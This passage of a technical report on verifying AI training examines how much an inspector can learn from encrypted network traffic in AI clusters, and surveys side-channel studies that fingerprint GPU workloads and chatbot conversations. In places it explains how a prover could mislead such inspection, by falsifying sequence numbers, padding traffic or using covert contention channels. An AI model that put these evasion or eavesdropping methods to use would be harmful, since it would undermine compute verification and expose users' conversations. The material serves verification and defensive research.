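| 0 | 0 | Nothing from the original UDP header onward |
| 1 | 4 | Port numbers, which identify the traffic as RoCEv2 |
| 5 | 20 | Also the operation, queue pair and RDMA sequence number |
| 9 | 36 | Also the memory address, remote key and total length of the write |

With an offset of 9, an inspector could read every header of the original write while the gradients stayed encrypted. Google uses the feature to attribute traffic to applications, which Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh say is not feasible with IPsec. The offset is also readable, so the inspector can check it in each packet.

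Linux does not currently offer this arrangement for RoCEv2, because it supports PSP only for TCP connections (Linux kernel documentation, *PSP Security Protocol*) and RoCEv2 uses UDP. An operator would need a different implementation to protect the example write with PSP. An earlier version of the patches, also archived by Openwall (2025), sets the offset to 0.

### Ultra Ethernet and InfiniBand

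The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, is developing a successor to RoCEv2 for AI clusters. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, version 1.0 of the specification appeared in June 2025 and defines a Transport Security Sublayer (TSS). The new transport and RoCE will probably coexist for some time, according to the same article. The consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) still list TSS among the contents.

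TSS works end to end, so only the network adapters, not switches, need to support it, according to Rambus, which sells circuit designs for it. The operator can leave parts of the transport headers readable for inspection and debugging, much as with PSP's offset.

Ultra Ethernet also organizes traffic by job. According to SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks*, each endpoint belongs to one job and can communicate only with endpoints that share its job number. A job can also have its own encrypted domain. If the job number were readable, an inspector could list all the servers working on one training run without comparing their traffic patterns.

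InfiniBand has no widely used counterpart to MACsec or IPsec. Its packets contain several "keys", including the remote key in the example, but these are access codes sent in plaintext. An operator who wants to keep the data secret has to encrypt it before handing it to the adapter. This encrypts only the payload, so the operation, queue pair, sequence number and total length stay readable. An inspector would therefore learn more from such traffic than from RoCEv2 traffic under IPsec.

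### What an inspector can rebuild

Under PSP or transport-mode IPsec, the inspector can map which servers exchange data by collecting pairs of source and destination addresses. In a conventional training run with many copies of the model, this map would show which servers take part in the same all-reduce.

An inspector can use sequence numbers to count packets, even for periods when nobody was recording. Suppose an inspector captures ESP packet number 5,000,000 and, ten seconds later, packet number 29,000,000 with the same SPI. The sender has sent 24 million packets in between. If each carried 4 KB, the total is about 98 GB.

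ESP sequence numbers could help a verifier who cannot record every link. Cankaya proposes fitting splitters to all the optical links between pods and connecting the recording equipment to one of 256 fibres at a time, chosen at random. The sequence numbers would show how many packets a link carried while its fibre was not being recorded. However, the readable number has only 32 bits. At 400 Gb/s, a stream of 4 KB writes would use up all its values in about six minutes, so the verifier would have to return to each fibre more often than that.

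The prover's software generates the numbers, which limits their value as evidence. Kent's standard requires the sender to increase the number by one for each packet, but Hopps points out that a receiver would accept a stream containing only even numbers. A prover could therefore skip numbers to exaggerate its traffic or, because it controls both ends, reuse them to understate it. The inspector can test for both while connected by comparing the numbers with a count of the packets.

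A gap in the sequence numbers indicates that packets were lost before they reached the tap or took another path. Loss also distorts estimates of volume, because many RoCEv2 adapters resend a lost packet along with everything that followed it. ESP gives the resent packets new numbers, so the inspector counts the same data twice. In an unencrypted packet, the repeated RDMA sequence number would reveal the duplication. PSP has no packet counter of its own, and its timestamps cannot show how many packets are missing.

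Packet lengths can also reveal where one write ends and the next begins. In the standard RoCEv2 format, only the first packet of a write has the 16-byte extended header, so a 1 MB write consists of one slightly longer packet followed by 255 others. MACsec, ESP and PSP all preserve this difference unless the operator adds padding, so the inspector can recognize the first packet and count the rest to find the size of the write. This is a deduction from the packet format. The method would work best when A sends one write at a time, because the packets mix if A sends several writes to B at once. The inspector could sort them under PSP with a separate SPI for each connection, but not in a shared IPsec tunnel.

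### Hiding size, timing and volume

IPsec includes some protection, which Kent calls traffic flow confidentiality, against this kind of analysis. The sender can add padding inside the encrypted part of a packet if the original packet contains its own length, so that the receiver can discard the excess. The sender can also transmit dummy packets, which an inspector cannot tell from real ones because the marker that identifies them is encrypted.

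Padding every packet to the same size uses much more bandwidth. If A and B padded all their packets to 9,000 bytes, the example write would take up more than twice its normal space, and B's acknowledgement, an IP packet of 48 bytes before encryption, would grow to 9,000 bytes.

IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS), defined in Hopps's standard, reduces this waste. It sends fixed-size packets at a constant rate and fills each one with whatever data is waiting, combining small packets or splitting large ones as needed. When there is enough data to fill 9,000-byte packets, the overhead is 0.65 percent, or about 27 bytes for the example. An inspector sees only a steady stream between two endpoints.

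Padding adds more overhead when there is little to send. Suppose A's training traffic needs 400 Gb/s for a fifth of each training cycle and nothing for the rest. A constant 400 Gb/s stream would be four-fifths padding. A constant 80 Gb/s stream would avoid the padding, but each exchange of gradients would take five times as long, and the GPUs might have to wait for it.

Constant streams also suit a link between two sites much better than a network of many servers. In a cluster of 1,000 servers, A would need 999 tunnels to hide which servers it communicates with. Dividing a 400 Gb/s connection equally would leave each tunnel about 0.4 Gb/s, too little for most training traffic. Kent judged constant-rate traffic "unlikely to be practical in many contexts" for this reason.

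IP-TFS has a second mode that slows down when the network is congested, and an observer can see these changes in rate. Hopps considers this safe as long as the hidden traffic does not predictably affect the congestion. A training run might not meet that condition if its servers also send large bursts outside the tunnels. The constant-rate mode avoids the problem, but the standard permits it only where the user controls the whole path, as a prover does inside its own data center.

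MAC privacy protection, which IEEE standard 802.1AEdk added to MACsec in 2023, works on a single cable. It puts whole Ethernet frames, including their hardware addresses, inside new frames that MACsec then encrypts. The sender can pad the new frames individually or send a constant stream of equal-sized frames. Because each cable connects only two devices, the sender can maintain a constant stream without dividing the bandwidth among hundreds of destinations, and the padding uses capacity that would otherwise go unused. A prover could hide its traffic volume from cable taps with little loss of speed. But each switch would still remove the padding and encryption, so an inspector inside the switch would see the real traffic.

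Data can also be encrypted in the optical transport network (OTN), the equipment that carries traffic over long-distance fibre. OTN equipment sends fixed-size frames continuously, whether or not there is customer data to carry. A 100 Gb/s OTN line sends a 16,320-byte frame about every 1.17 microseconds. If the equipment encrypts the whole payload, idle periods look the same as busy ones. Ethernet also transmits continuously, but under MACsec alone an observer can still distinguish the idle signal from frames. A tap on an encrypted OTN line would reveal little more than that the line was working and how fast it ran, from which an inspector could calculate the maximum amount of data it might have carried but not the actual amount.

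### Which protocols AI clusters use

PSP has the clearest record of use in large data centers. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh reported in 2022 that Google used it for traffic within and between its data centers, and *Offload-friendly network encryption in the kernel* (Alden, 2024) also describes it as the protocol for connections inside them. Google used IPsec between sites where it had to work with other companies' equipment, and TLS for connections to users. Cankaya's claim that Google leaves the links between its TPUs unencrypted is consistent with these reports, because those links are separate from the network that joins the host computers.

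MACsec and IPsec are widely deployed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, but it is unclear how many AI clusters use them on the network that carries gradients. Cankaya believes that NVIDIA's encryption extends to the storage network, where its BlueField adapters encrypt the traffic.

Operators may combine several protocols in future. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that AI networks need MACsec, IPsec and TSS in complementary roles. If A encrypted the write with IPsec and its cable also used MACsec, a tap on the cable would show only the MACsec fields. An inspector at the switch could read the IPsec fields but not the gradients.

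Features that hide traffic volume seem to be rarer. strongSwan, an open-source IPsec program, documents its support for IP-TFS in *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*. Vendors sell OTN encryption for links between sites. There appear to be no public reports of IP-TFS or MAC privacy protection being used on an AI cluster's internal network.

| Protection | Bytes added to the 4 KB write | Readable on the cable, besides time | Where the encryption ends | Reported use |
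|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 24 or 32 | Hardware addresses at each end of the cable, packet number, length | Every switch | Widespread in general; extent in AI clusters unclear |
| IPsec ESP, transport mode | 36 | Server addresses, SPI, packet number, length | The two servers | Widespread in general; extent in AI clusters unclear |
| IPsec ESP, tunnel mode | 56 | Addresses of the tunnel's endpoints, SPI, packet number, length | The tunnel's endpoints | Google, for some links between sites |
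| PSP, offset 0 | 40 or 48 | Server addresses, SPI, sender's timestamp, length | The two servers | Google, within and between data centers |
| PSP, offset 9 | 40 | Also all the RoCEv2 headers | The two servers | None reported for RoCEv2 |
| Ultra Ethernet TSS | A security header and an authentication tag | Network addresses, length; optionally parts of the transport headers | The two network adapters | Specification since 2025; circuit designs on sale |
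| InfiniBand with data encrypted beforehand | Depends on the software | All headers, including the length of the write | The software at each end | InfiniBand is common; extent of encryption unclear |
| IP-TFS | About 27 in a full tunnel | Addresses of the tunnel's endpoints, constant rate | The tunnel's endpoints | Software available; none reported in AI clusters |
| MACsec with MAC privacy protection | Depends on the settings | Hardware addresses at each end of the cable; a constant rate, if chosen | Every switch | Standard only, as far as public reports show |
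| OTN encryption | None to the packet itself | Speed and condition of the line | Transport equipment at each end | On sale for links between sites |

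## Laboratory attacks that read accelerator links by size and timing

Encryption leaves the size and timing of transfers visible on most of the links described so far. Security researchers have tested how much an attacker can learn from such signals, usually by running a spy program on the same machine as the victim's program. Two early studies instead examined what a probe on the wires could reveal, and only one of them needed the content of the PCIe traffic.

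### Content and pattern on the PCIe link

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a company sells its neural network inside a locked machine. The customer cannot read the model on the host computer but can open the case and attach a probe between the CPU and the GPU. The researchers used a commercial PCIe analyzer as the probe and tested three consumer graphics cards, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti.

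The researchers first ran models they already knew to build a database that matched the binary code of GPU kernels to types of layer. They could do this because the CPU sends the GPU a kernel for each layer of a network. They then recorded the traffic from the victim's model while it classified a single image, which produced millions of packets. Many were out of order, and only 1 to 2 percent were useful. The researchers sorted the packets, looked up each kernel in the database and copied the weights from the data transfers. They rebuilt three image classifiers in 5 to 17 minutes each, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

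Encryption defeats this attack because the kernels and weights both travel in the payload. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) names PCIe encryption as a possible defense.

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), which came a year before Hermes, describes an attempt to work out a network's structure without reading any payload. The attack assumes an observer with two probes. The one on the PCIe link shows when each kernel starts and finishes, and the size of each copy between CPU and GPU. The one on the memory bus, which connects the GPU's processor to its memory chips, shows the time and address of each request and whether it is a read or a write.

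For each kernel, Hu and colleagues calculated six numbers:

- how long it ran
- how much data it read
- how much it wrote
- the ratio of reading to writing
- the ratio of its input to its output
- how far back in the sequence its inputs came from

Different layers often produce similar measurements, and a classifier that considered each kernel alone got about 30 percent wrong. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition that uses neighboring words to identify an unclear one. Networks also follow common patterns, such as placing a normalization step after a convolution, and the classifier learned these from thousands of randomly generated networks. To find the connections between layers, the researchers checked which layers read from addresses that earlier layers had written to. They then estimated each layer's size from the volume of data.

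The error rate is the number of corrections needed to fix the predicted sequence of layers, divided by the length of the true sequence. It was 2 percent for VGG16, a simple image classifier, and 13 percent for the more complicated NASNet. Adding 30 percent random noise to the read and write volumes raised the average error on the random networks from 8 to 16 percent. Hu and colleagues collected the data with NVIDIA's profiling software on a K40 GPU instead of physical probes, so a real recording might have been noisier.

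The researchers say the attack works even when the data is encrypted, but some of its inputs would be harder to obtain on a current system. An observer can still see copy sizes, even when the data passes through a staging buffer, and these show how much data enters and leaves the model. Kernel times are only partly recoverable. The observer can time the encrypted messages on the link but has to guess which ones start a kernel, and CUDA graphs leave fewer starts to time.

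The addresses and volumes on the memory bus would stay visible even if the memory's contents were encrypted, but they never cross the PCIe link. Five of the six numbers depend on them, as do the connections between layers. The K40's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where a probe might reach the wires, but the H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor. An inspector with a PCIe probe would therefore see only approximate kernel times and copy sizes. The published error rates do not apply to those measurements alone.

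### Timing a shared NVLink

An attacker can observe traffic between GPUs without a probe by measuring contention, the slowdown when two programs use the same link. A spy program repeatedly sends a small, fixed amount of data over the link and times each transfer. The transfers take longer when the victim's program is also sending data, so the attacker can infer the victim's traffic from the delays.

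In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) timed NVLink transfers on two V100 GPUs. A test transfer took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was idle and 68,000 when another program was using it. They then recorded the delays while running four molecular-dynamics programs. The four traces look different to the eye, but the study includes no classifier and gives no accuracy figure.

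A year later, several of the same researchers published *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), which used a server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. The victim ran one of 18 programs, of which eight were molecular-dynamics simulations and ten were training runs of small neural networks on images of handwritten digits. The spy recorded delays and also read NVIDIA's performance counters, which report the bytes received on each NVLink, including other users' traffic.

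The researchers recorded each program 50 times, trained a classifier on 80 percent of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The classifier used 12 simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum over a short period. The table gives the best F1 scores in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's identifications of a program that were correct) with recall (the share of that program's runs it found). Guessing would score about 6 percent.

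| GPUs used by the victim | P100, delays only | P100, delays and counters | V100, delays only | V100, delays and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7 | 92.2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

The top score corresponds to about four mistakes in 180 test recordings. Scores on the V100s fell as the victim used more GPUs, which the researchers attribute to the more complex layout of the links. Another possible reason is that the spy monitored the links at one point and so saw a smaller share of the traffic.

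In the cross-VM experiment, the researchers divided a machine with four V100s into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. The victim used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to render one of 50 cartoon characters against the same background and from the same camera angle. An unused NVLink connected the victim's GPUs to the spy's. The spy read the byte counter on its own GPU and identified the character with an F1 score of 88.6. The victim's data did not cross this link, but the counter still registered a pattern that correlated with the data.

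In a test with the 50 characters, reading the counter only once a second still gave an F1 score above 40, compared with 2 for guessing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's slower monitoring program would lose more detail, but an inspector of a long training run would have weeks of readings.

Encrypting NVLink should not remove either signal, but the study could not test this because the P100 and V100 predate NVLink encryption. Restricting access to the counters may do more to stop an attacker. In 2019, NVIDIA released a driver that can reserve the counters for administrators, and confidential computing disables NVIDIA's profiling tools. The delays would remain. When Zhang and colleagues used the delays to estimate the missing counter values, they still identified the characters with an F1 score above 83.

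*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, 2022) identified programs on another GPU in an NVIDIA DGX server using a different signal, the pattern of hits and misses in that GPU's cache. The attack requires a spy program that can disturb the cache, so an inspector who only recorded link traffic could not use it.

### Congestion on PCIe

PCIe links also slow down when several devices share them. In *Invisible Probe*, Tan, Wan and colleagues (2021) placed the attacker on a separate computer. The victim's server had a GPU and an RDMA network card behind the same PCIe switch. The attacker repeatedly read the server's memory through the network card and timed the replies, which slowed when GPU traffic filled the shared link. In a laboratory with one server and one PC, the attack correctly identified 96.31 percent of the web pages the victim's GPU displayed. The researchers also used it to infer which machine-learning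 model a victim was training.

In a second version, the attacker timed a solid-state drive that shared a connection with the victim's network card. The attacker identified web pages this way with 91.02 percent accuracy on Alibaba's public cloud, where the researchers had less control over conditions.

Side, Yao and Zhang (2022), in *LockedDown*, timed transfers on the direct link between a CPU and a GPU that the attacker and victim shared. They identified web pages with up to 95.2 percent accuracy in ordinary browsers and up to 90.6 percent in Tor, a browser designed to hide which sites a person visits. They doubted that the shared PCIe layout in *Invisible Probe* was common, because most GPUs have their own PCIe lanes. This is true of a typical desktop computer, but Tan and colleagues cite a deep-learning server with eight GPUs whose processor has only three full-width PCIe connections,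 so some devices must share them.

Both attacks respond to the amount of traffic, which encryption barely changes, but an inspector would have little reason to use them. To get stable measurements, Side and colleagues filled 77 percent of the link's capacity with their own data, which would slow the prover's work. A probe on the link could record each packet's size directly without adding traffic.

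### GPUs that share only main memory

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no shared link. The attacker and the victim used separate GPUs in the same computer, with no NVLink between them. Both GPUs exchanged data with the computer's main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own part of that memory, and the reads slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to another part.

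The delay depended mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim wrote to. At a constant 4 GB per second, writing repeatedly to a small region had little effect, while spreading the same traffic over a large region added about 80 nanoseconds to each read. The researchers trace this to the IOMMU, which translates the memory addresses devices use and has to look up more of them when the data is spread out. The signal disappeared when they switched off address translation.

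The victim ran a language model that kept some of its weights in main memory, so data moved constantly while it generated an answer. The attacker estimated the answer's length by measuring how long the delays lasted. The researchers tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a server with Blackwell workstation GPUs. When they fixed the length of each answer in advance, the rank correlation between the estimated and true lengths was 0.95 or higher (1 means a perfect ordering). The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided for itself when to stop.

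These correlations include only the runs in which the software could separate one request from the next. For the three larger models, it failed in three of nine runs. Requests a second or less apart merged into one. For most models, a simple measure of machine load also sorted answers into short, medium and long about as well as the timing attack did.

The attacker could sometimes tell when a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for refusals and answers, reached 0.955 for the smallest model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The attack failed on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused and wrote answers of normal length to the forbidden prompts.

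Song and colleagues found no leak in a common production setup that combines vLLM, a widely used serving program, with LMCache, which moves stored intermediate results to main memory. Their detector scored between 0.495 and 0.497, again no better than guessing. This setup sends data in short bursts at a low average rate, while the attack seems to need a sustained flow of at least about 2 GB per second.

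The signal depends on where and when data moves, so encryption alone would not hide it. The staging buffer used in confidential computing might. In the researchers' tests, transfers through an intermediate buffer produced no signal, possibly because the transfers reused a small region of memory. The researchers did not test confidential computing.

*PAGE404* (2026) describes a related leak in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. Hardware counters track how often a program uses each page of memory and trigger page moves from CPU to GPU memory. Users of separate GPU partitions share these counters. An attacker could use them to identify which language model another user was running and measure the length of its inputs and outputs.

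### From attacker to inspector

These attackers chose from short lists of programs they had already recorded, which makes high scores easier to reach. The machines had at most eight GPUs, and the victims did not try to disguise their work. The results show that traffic patterns contain usable information, but the scores do not predict how well an inspector would do in a data center.

The experiments also weren't designed to distinguish training from inference, which is what an inspector would need to do. All ten neural networks in *NVBleed* were being trained, and all the language models Song and colleagues tested were answering requests. The inspector's task may be easier because it does not require telling two similar networks apart, but the inspector's method would have to work on models and software the inspector has never seen.

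An inspector would have much better measurements than these attackers because, with the prover's consent, the inspector could record many links at once and measure sizes directly instead of inferring them from delays. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the normal reading time drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, more than the signal, which was one reason the software failed to separate requests. Packet timestamps from a tap would not have that problem. The inspector could also ask the prover to run known workloads for comparison.

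The prover, however, could change the traffic. Song and colleagues tested one such defense, in which the victim always used 256 MiB of main memory. Even after the attacker retrained on the disguised traffic, its accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.47, no better than chance. They did not measure how much the defense would slow a production system. The defense hid only the difference between two small workloads, and disguising a large training run would take far more padding.

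A prover could also use contention to send messages by having one program slow a shared resource in a pattern that another program reads. Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second this way with almost no errors, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in 13 seconds. *NVBleed* reached about 70,000 bits per second over NVLink. Even at that speed, sending 100 MB of gradients would take more than three hours, so these channels are better suited to leaking secrets than to hiding a training run.

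| Study | Signal | Survives encryption? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Content of PCIe packets | No | Complete copies of three image classifiers |
| Hu and colleagues | Kernel times and copy sizes on PCIe; addresses and volumes on the memory bus | Copy sizes do, kernel times in part; memory requests do, but a PCIe probe cannot see them | 2 to 13 percent errors in the sequence of layers, with a profiler in place of probes |
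| Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond the Bridge* | Delays on NVLink | Probably; not tested | Visibly different traces for four programs |
| Zhang and colleagues, *NVBleed* | Delays and byte counters on NVLink | Delays probably do; access to counters in confidential mode is uncertain | Best F1 scores of 73 to 98 for 18 programs; 88.6 for 50 characters across virtual machines |
| Tan and colleagues | Delays on a shared PCIe switch or hub | Probably; not tested | 96.31 percent of web pages in the laboratory, 91.02 percent in a public cloud |
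| Side and colleagues | Delays on the link between CPU and GPU | Probably; not tested | Up to 95.2 percent of web pages, or 90.6 percent in Tor |
| Song and colleagues | Delays in reading main memory | Encryption alone would not hide it; a staging buffer might | Rank correlation of 0.95 or higher for fixed answer lengths when requests could be separated; no leak from a production setup |

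## Classifying encrypted web and chatbot traffic in the laboratory

Researchers have identified web pages from encrypted traffic since the late 1990s, using much larger collections of recordings than the accelerator studies had. More recently, they have applied similar methods to chatbots. Some of these experiments tested how much an observer can learn from totals alone, as an inspector with only byte counts would have to.

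### How website fingerprinting works

Suppose an eavesdropper wants to know which of 100 web pages a person visits over an encrypted connection. The eavesdropper first visits each page many times over the same kind of connection and records the packets. Each recording is a trace, and its label is the name of the page. For every packet, the trace contains three values:

(time, size, direction)

The eavesdropper calculates features from each trace, such as the total bytes in each direction, the duration of the visit and the size of each burst. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction. If a browser sends 300 bytes, receives packets of 1,500 and 700 bytes, and then sends 200 bytes, the trace has three bursts of 300, 2,200 and 200 bytes.

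A classifier then learns which feature values go with which page. The eavesdropper tests it on traces not used in training, and its accuracy is the share of those traces it labels correctly. To carry out the attack, the eavesdropper records the victim's traffic, isolates a single visit, calculates the same features and uses the classifier to predict the page.

In a closed-world test, the eavesdropper monitors every page the victim might visit. An open-world test includes mostly unmonitored pages, so the classifier also has to recognize when a visit matches none of the monitored ones. Researchers report how many visits to monitored pages it detects and how often it raises a false alarm. Inspecting a data center is an open-world problem, because the prover may run software that the inspector has never recorded.

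### Early attacks based on size

The first attacks worked because encryption preserves length. In 1998, Cheng and Avnur identified 96 percent of 489 pages from the sizes of the files that make up each page, according to a comparison in *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* (2014). In 2002, Sun and colleagues ran an early open-world test on 100,000 pages, of which they monitored 2,000. They detected 75 percent of the visits to monitored pages, with false alarms on 1.5 percent of the others.

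Later attacks did not need file sizes. Herrmann and colleagues (2009) counted the packets of each length sent in each direction, and identified 97 percent of 775 pages over SSH, a common type of encrypted tunnel. The same method identified only 3 percent on Tor, which sends all its data in 512-byte cells. In 2011, Panchenko and colleagues raised the figure for Tor to 55 percent by using features that did not depend on packet length.

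### How much total bytes, time and bursts reveal

Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012), in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, tested whether padding could stop such attacks. They used existing recordings of encrypted visits to 775 pages. In each trial they picked a random set of pages, trained the classifiers on 16 traces of each page and tested them on four more. They padded both groups of traces, so the attacker always trained on traffic padded in the same way as the test traffic.

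The researchers tried nine kinds of padding. Some added a random number of bytes to each packet, while others rounded the packet's length up, for example to a multiple of 128 bytes. The most thorough of these padded every packet to the maximum length, about 1,500 bytes. In direct target sampling, the sender chose another page to imitate, then split and padded its own packets until their lengths followed the distribution of packet lengths for that page.

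To find out what still leaked, Dyer and colleagues built classifiers that used only total time, total bytes in each direction, or the bytes in each burst. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of these and two earlier classifiers for 128 pages. Guessing would score less than 1 percent.

| Features used | No padding | Every packet at maximum size | Direct target sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
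| Total bytes in each direction | 80.1 | 62.7 | 41.2 |
| Bytes in each burst | 93.7 | 82.6 | 69.4 |
| Time, total bytes and bursts together | 93.9 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
| Packet lengths (Herrmann and colleagues) | 98.9 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Packet lengths, order and totals (Panchenko and colleagues) | 97.2 | 89.8 | 81.8 |
| *Extra data sent* | *0* | *58* | *67* |

Padding ruined the classifier that relied on packet lengths but had much less effect on the others. When every packet has the maximum size, the total is

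total bytes = number of packets × 1,500

and the number of packets was fairly consistent from one visit to the next. Random padding failed for a similar reason. It changed each total by a small amount compared with the differences between pages, whose median size was about 236,000 bytes. The bursts survived because they follow the structure of the page: one burst from the server may be an image, for instance.

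More padding did not reliably give more protection. Adding the same random number of bytes to every packet in a session increased traffic by 7 percent and lowered the Panchenko classifier's accuracy to 90.6 percent. Padding every packet to the maximum size added eight times as much traffic and lowered accuracy to 89.8 percent. A classifier that used only total bytes could still tell two pages apart at least 98 percent of the time against every kind of padding.

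Total load time became less useful for identifying a page as the list of possible pages grew, because many pages take about as long to load as some other page. Under the best padding, it identified the correct page 82 percent of the time when there were two possibilities, but only 3 percent of the time when there were 775.

### Deep learning on Tor

By 2018, three different classifiers had reached about 91 percent accuracy in closed-world tests on Tor. For one of them, k-fingerprinting, a ranking of features by usefulness placed simple packet counts above the order of packets and the gaps between them.

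In *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018), Sirinam, Imani and colleagues replaced hand-picked features with a convolutional neural network that finds useful patterns in the raw trace. They collected 1,000 traces from each of 95 sites, and the network identified the correct site for 98.3 percent of traces. In an open-world test with 20,000 unmonitored sites, it detected 94 percent of visits to monitored sites, and 99 percent of its alarms were correct.

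Because Tor makes all its cells the same size, an eavesdropper can use only their number, direction and timing. Rahman and colleagues studied timing in *Tik-Tok* (2020), one of the many later attacks listed in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025).

Recent work focuses more on building classifiers that still work when the traffic changes than on raising accuracy, which has little room left to improve. Two attacks from 2025, Count-Mamba and Swallow, were designed for this, as was *SCSM* (2026), a large model trained on traffic to recognize websites in new settings. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that recent attacks are more than 90 percent accurate in controlled experiments, but that many do much worse under other conditions.

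### The price of stronger defenses

A defense against all these attacks has to hide the totals and bursts as well as the packet lengths. Dyer and colleagues simulated one, BuFLO, that sends packets of *d* bytes every *ρ* milliseconds for at least *τ* milliseconds. If there is no real data to send, it sends dummy packets. The connection then needs a constant rate, in megabits per second, of

rate = 8*d* / (1,000*ρ*)

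or 0.2 Mb/s for 1,000-byte packets every 40 milliseconds. With no minimum duration, this setting nearly doubled the traffic and delayed each page by six seconds, but an attacker could still identify 27 percent of 128 pages. The stream stopped when the page had loaded, so its length gave away the page's size. Slowing the connection even made total time a better clue than it had been without the defense. In the most expensive setting, the stream lasted at least ten seconds and ran three times as fast. Accuracy fell to about 5 percent, at the cost of more than five times the original traffic.

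Later defenses were designed to lower overhead. Tamaraw and CS-BuFLO group pages of similar size and pad each one to match the largest in its group. Sirinam and colleagues report that they still need more than 130 percent extra data and that pages take two to four times as long to load. WTF-PAD adds dummy packets only when the connection is quiet and does not delay traffic. With Walkie-Talkie, the browser waits for one request to finish before sending the next. This makes the bursts simpler, so a little padding is enough to make two or more sites look alike.

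| Defense | Extra data | Delay | Best reported accuracy against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO, cheapest setting | 94% | 6.0 seconds | 27% of 128 pages |
| BuFLO, most expensive setting | 419% | 1.2 seconds | About 5% of 128 pages |
| WTF-PAD | 54% | None | 90% of 95 sites |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% longer | 49.7% of 95 sites |

Before *Deep Fingerprinting*, tests had suggested that the defenses WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie each kept attackers' accuracy below 30 percent. The paper's classifier overcame WTF-PAD almost completely. It reached 49.7 percent accuracy against Walkie-Talkie, close to the theoretical maximum.

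A prover has one advantage over a web user because a data-center link never has to stop. The length of a constant stream on that link need not reveal how much real data it carries, although much of the stream would be padding.

### Reading a chatbot's answer from token lengths

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that this exposes the length of each token. Some services put only the new token in each message. Others repeat the whole answer so far, in which case

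length of token *i* = size of message *i* − size of message *i* − 1

The eavesdropper gets a list of lengths, such as 1, 5, 3, 6, 5. Many sentences fit any such list, so the researchers trained two language models to guess the most likely one. The first reconstructed the opening segment of an answer, roughly a sentence. The second reconstructed the rest, using the previous segment as context. Both models learned the chatbot's typical patterns and stock phrases from a public collection of GPT-4 conversations.

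On 10,000 test answers, the attack captured the topic of the opening segment 54.5 percent of the time and reconstructed 28.9 percent of opening segments almost exactly. It captured the topic of 38 percent of whole answers. The researchers set their own threshold for success, which was lenient enough to accept a sentence about foods that help with weight loss in place of one about foods that help with mental focus. Training on general web text instead of GPT-4's answers cut the success rate for opening segments to 5 percent.

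The attack also worked on real traffic, but less well when services combined tokens. Its success rate was 38.2 percent for ChatGPT in a browser at quiet times, but 17.7 percent for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Of the 16 services the researchers examined, 11 exposed token lengths. Cloudflare, one of the 11, responded by adding a random amount of text to each message.

### Whisper Leak and the providers' defenses

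An eavesdropper may only want to know whether a conversation is about a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this for 28 commercial language models. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each one to every model 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each answer, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the gaps between them, then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions. They kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

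Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 percent when a classifier finds every target without a false alarm. They say guessing would score about 50 percent. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent.

Message size was usually a stronger signal than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100 from sizes alone and 64 from timing alone. The scores were closer for models that sent many tokens per message. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, which grouped about 55 tokens at a time, the highest scores were 82 from sizes and 83 from timing.

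McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a network where one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of these conversations without any false alarms. This is more than the data can support, because a single false alarm among the 11,716 unrelated questions would have cut the projected precision from 100 percent to about 19 percent.

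The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced defenses, while some other providers had declined or had not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text to each message, as Cloudflare had done. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to the defenses, the three methods tested had these effects:

| Defense | Score before | Score after | Cost |
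|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5 | 92.9 | Extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 | Text appears in larger steps |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1 | 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic |

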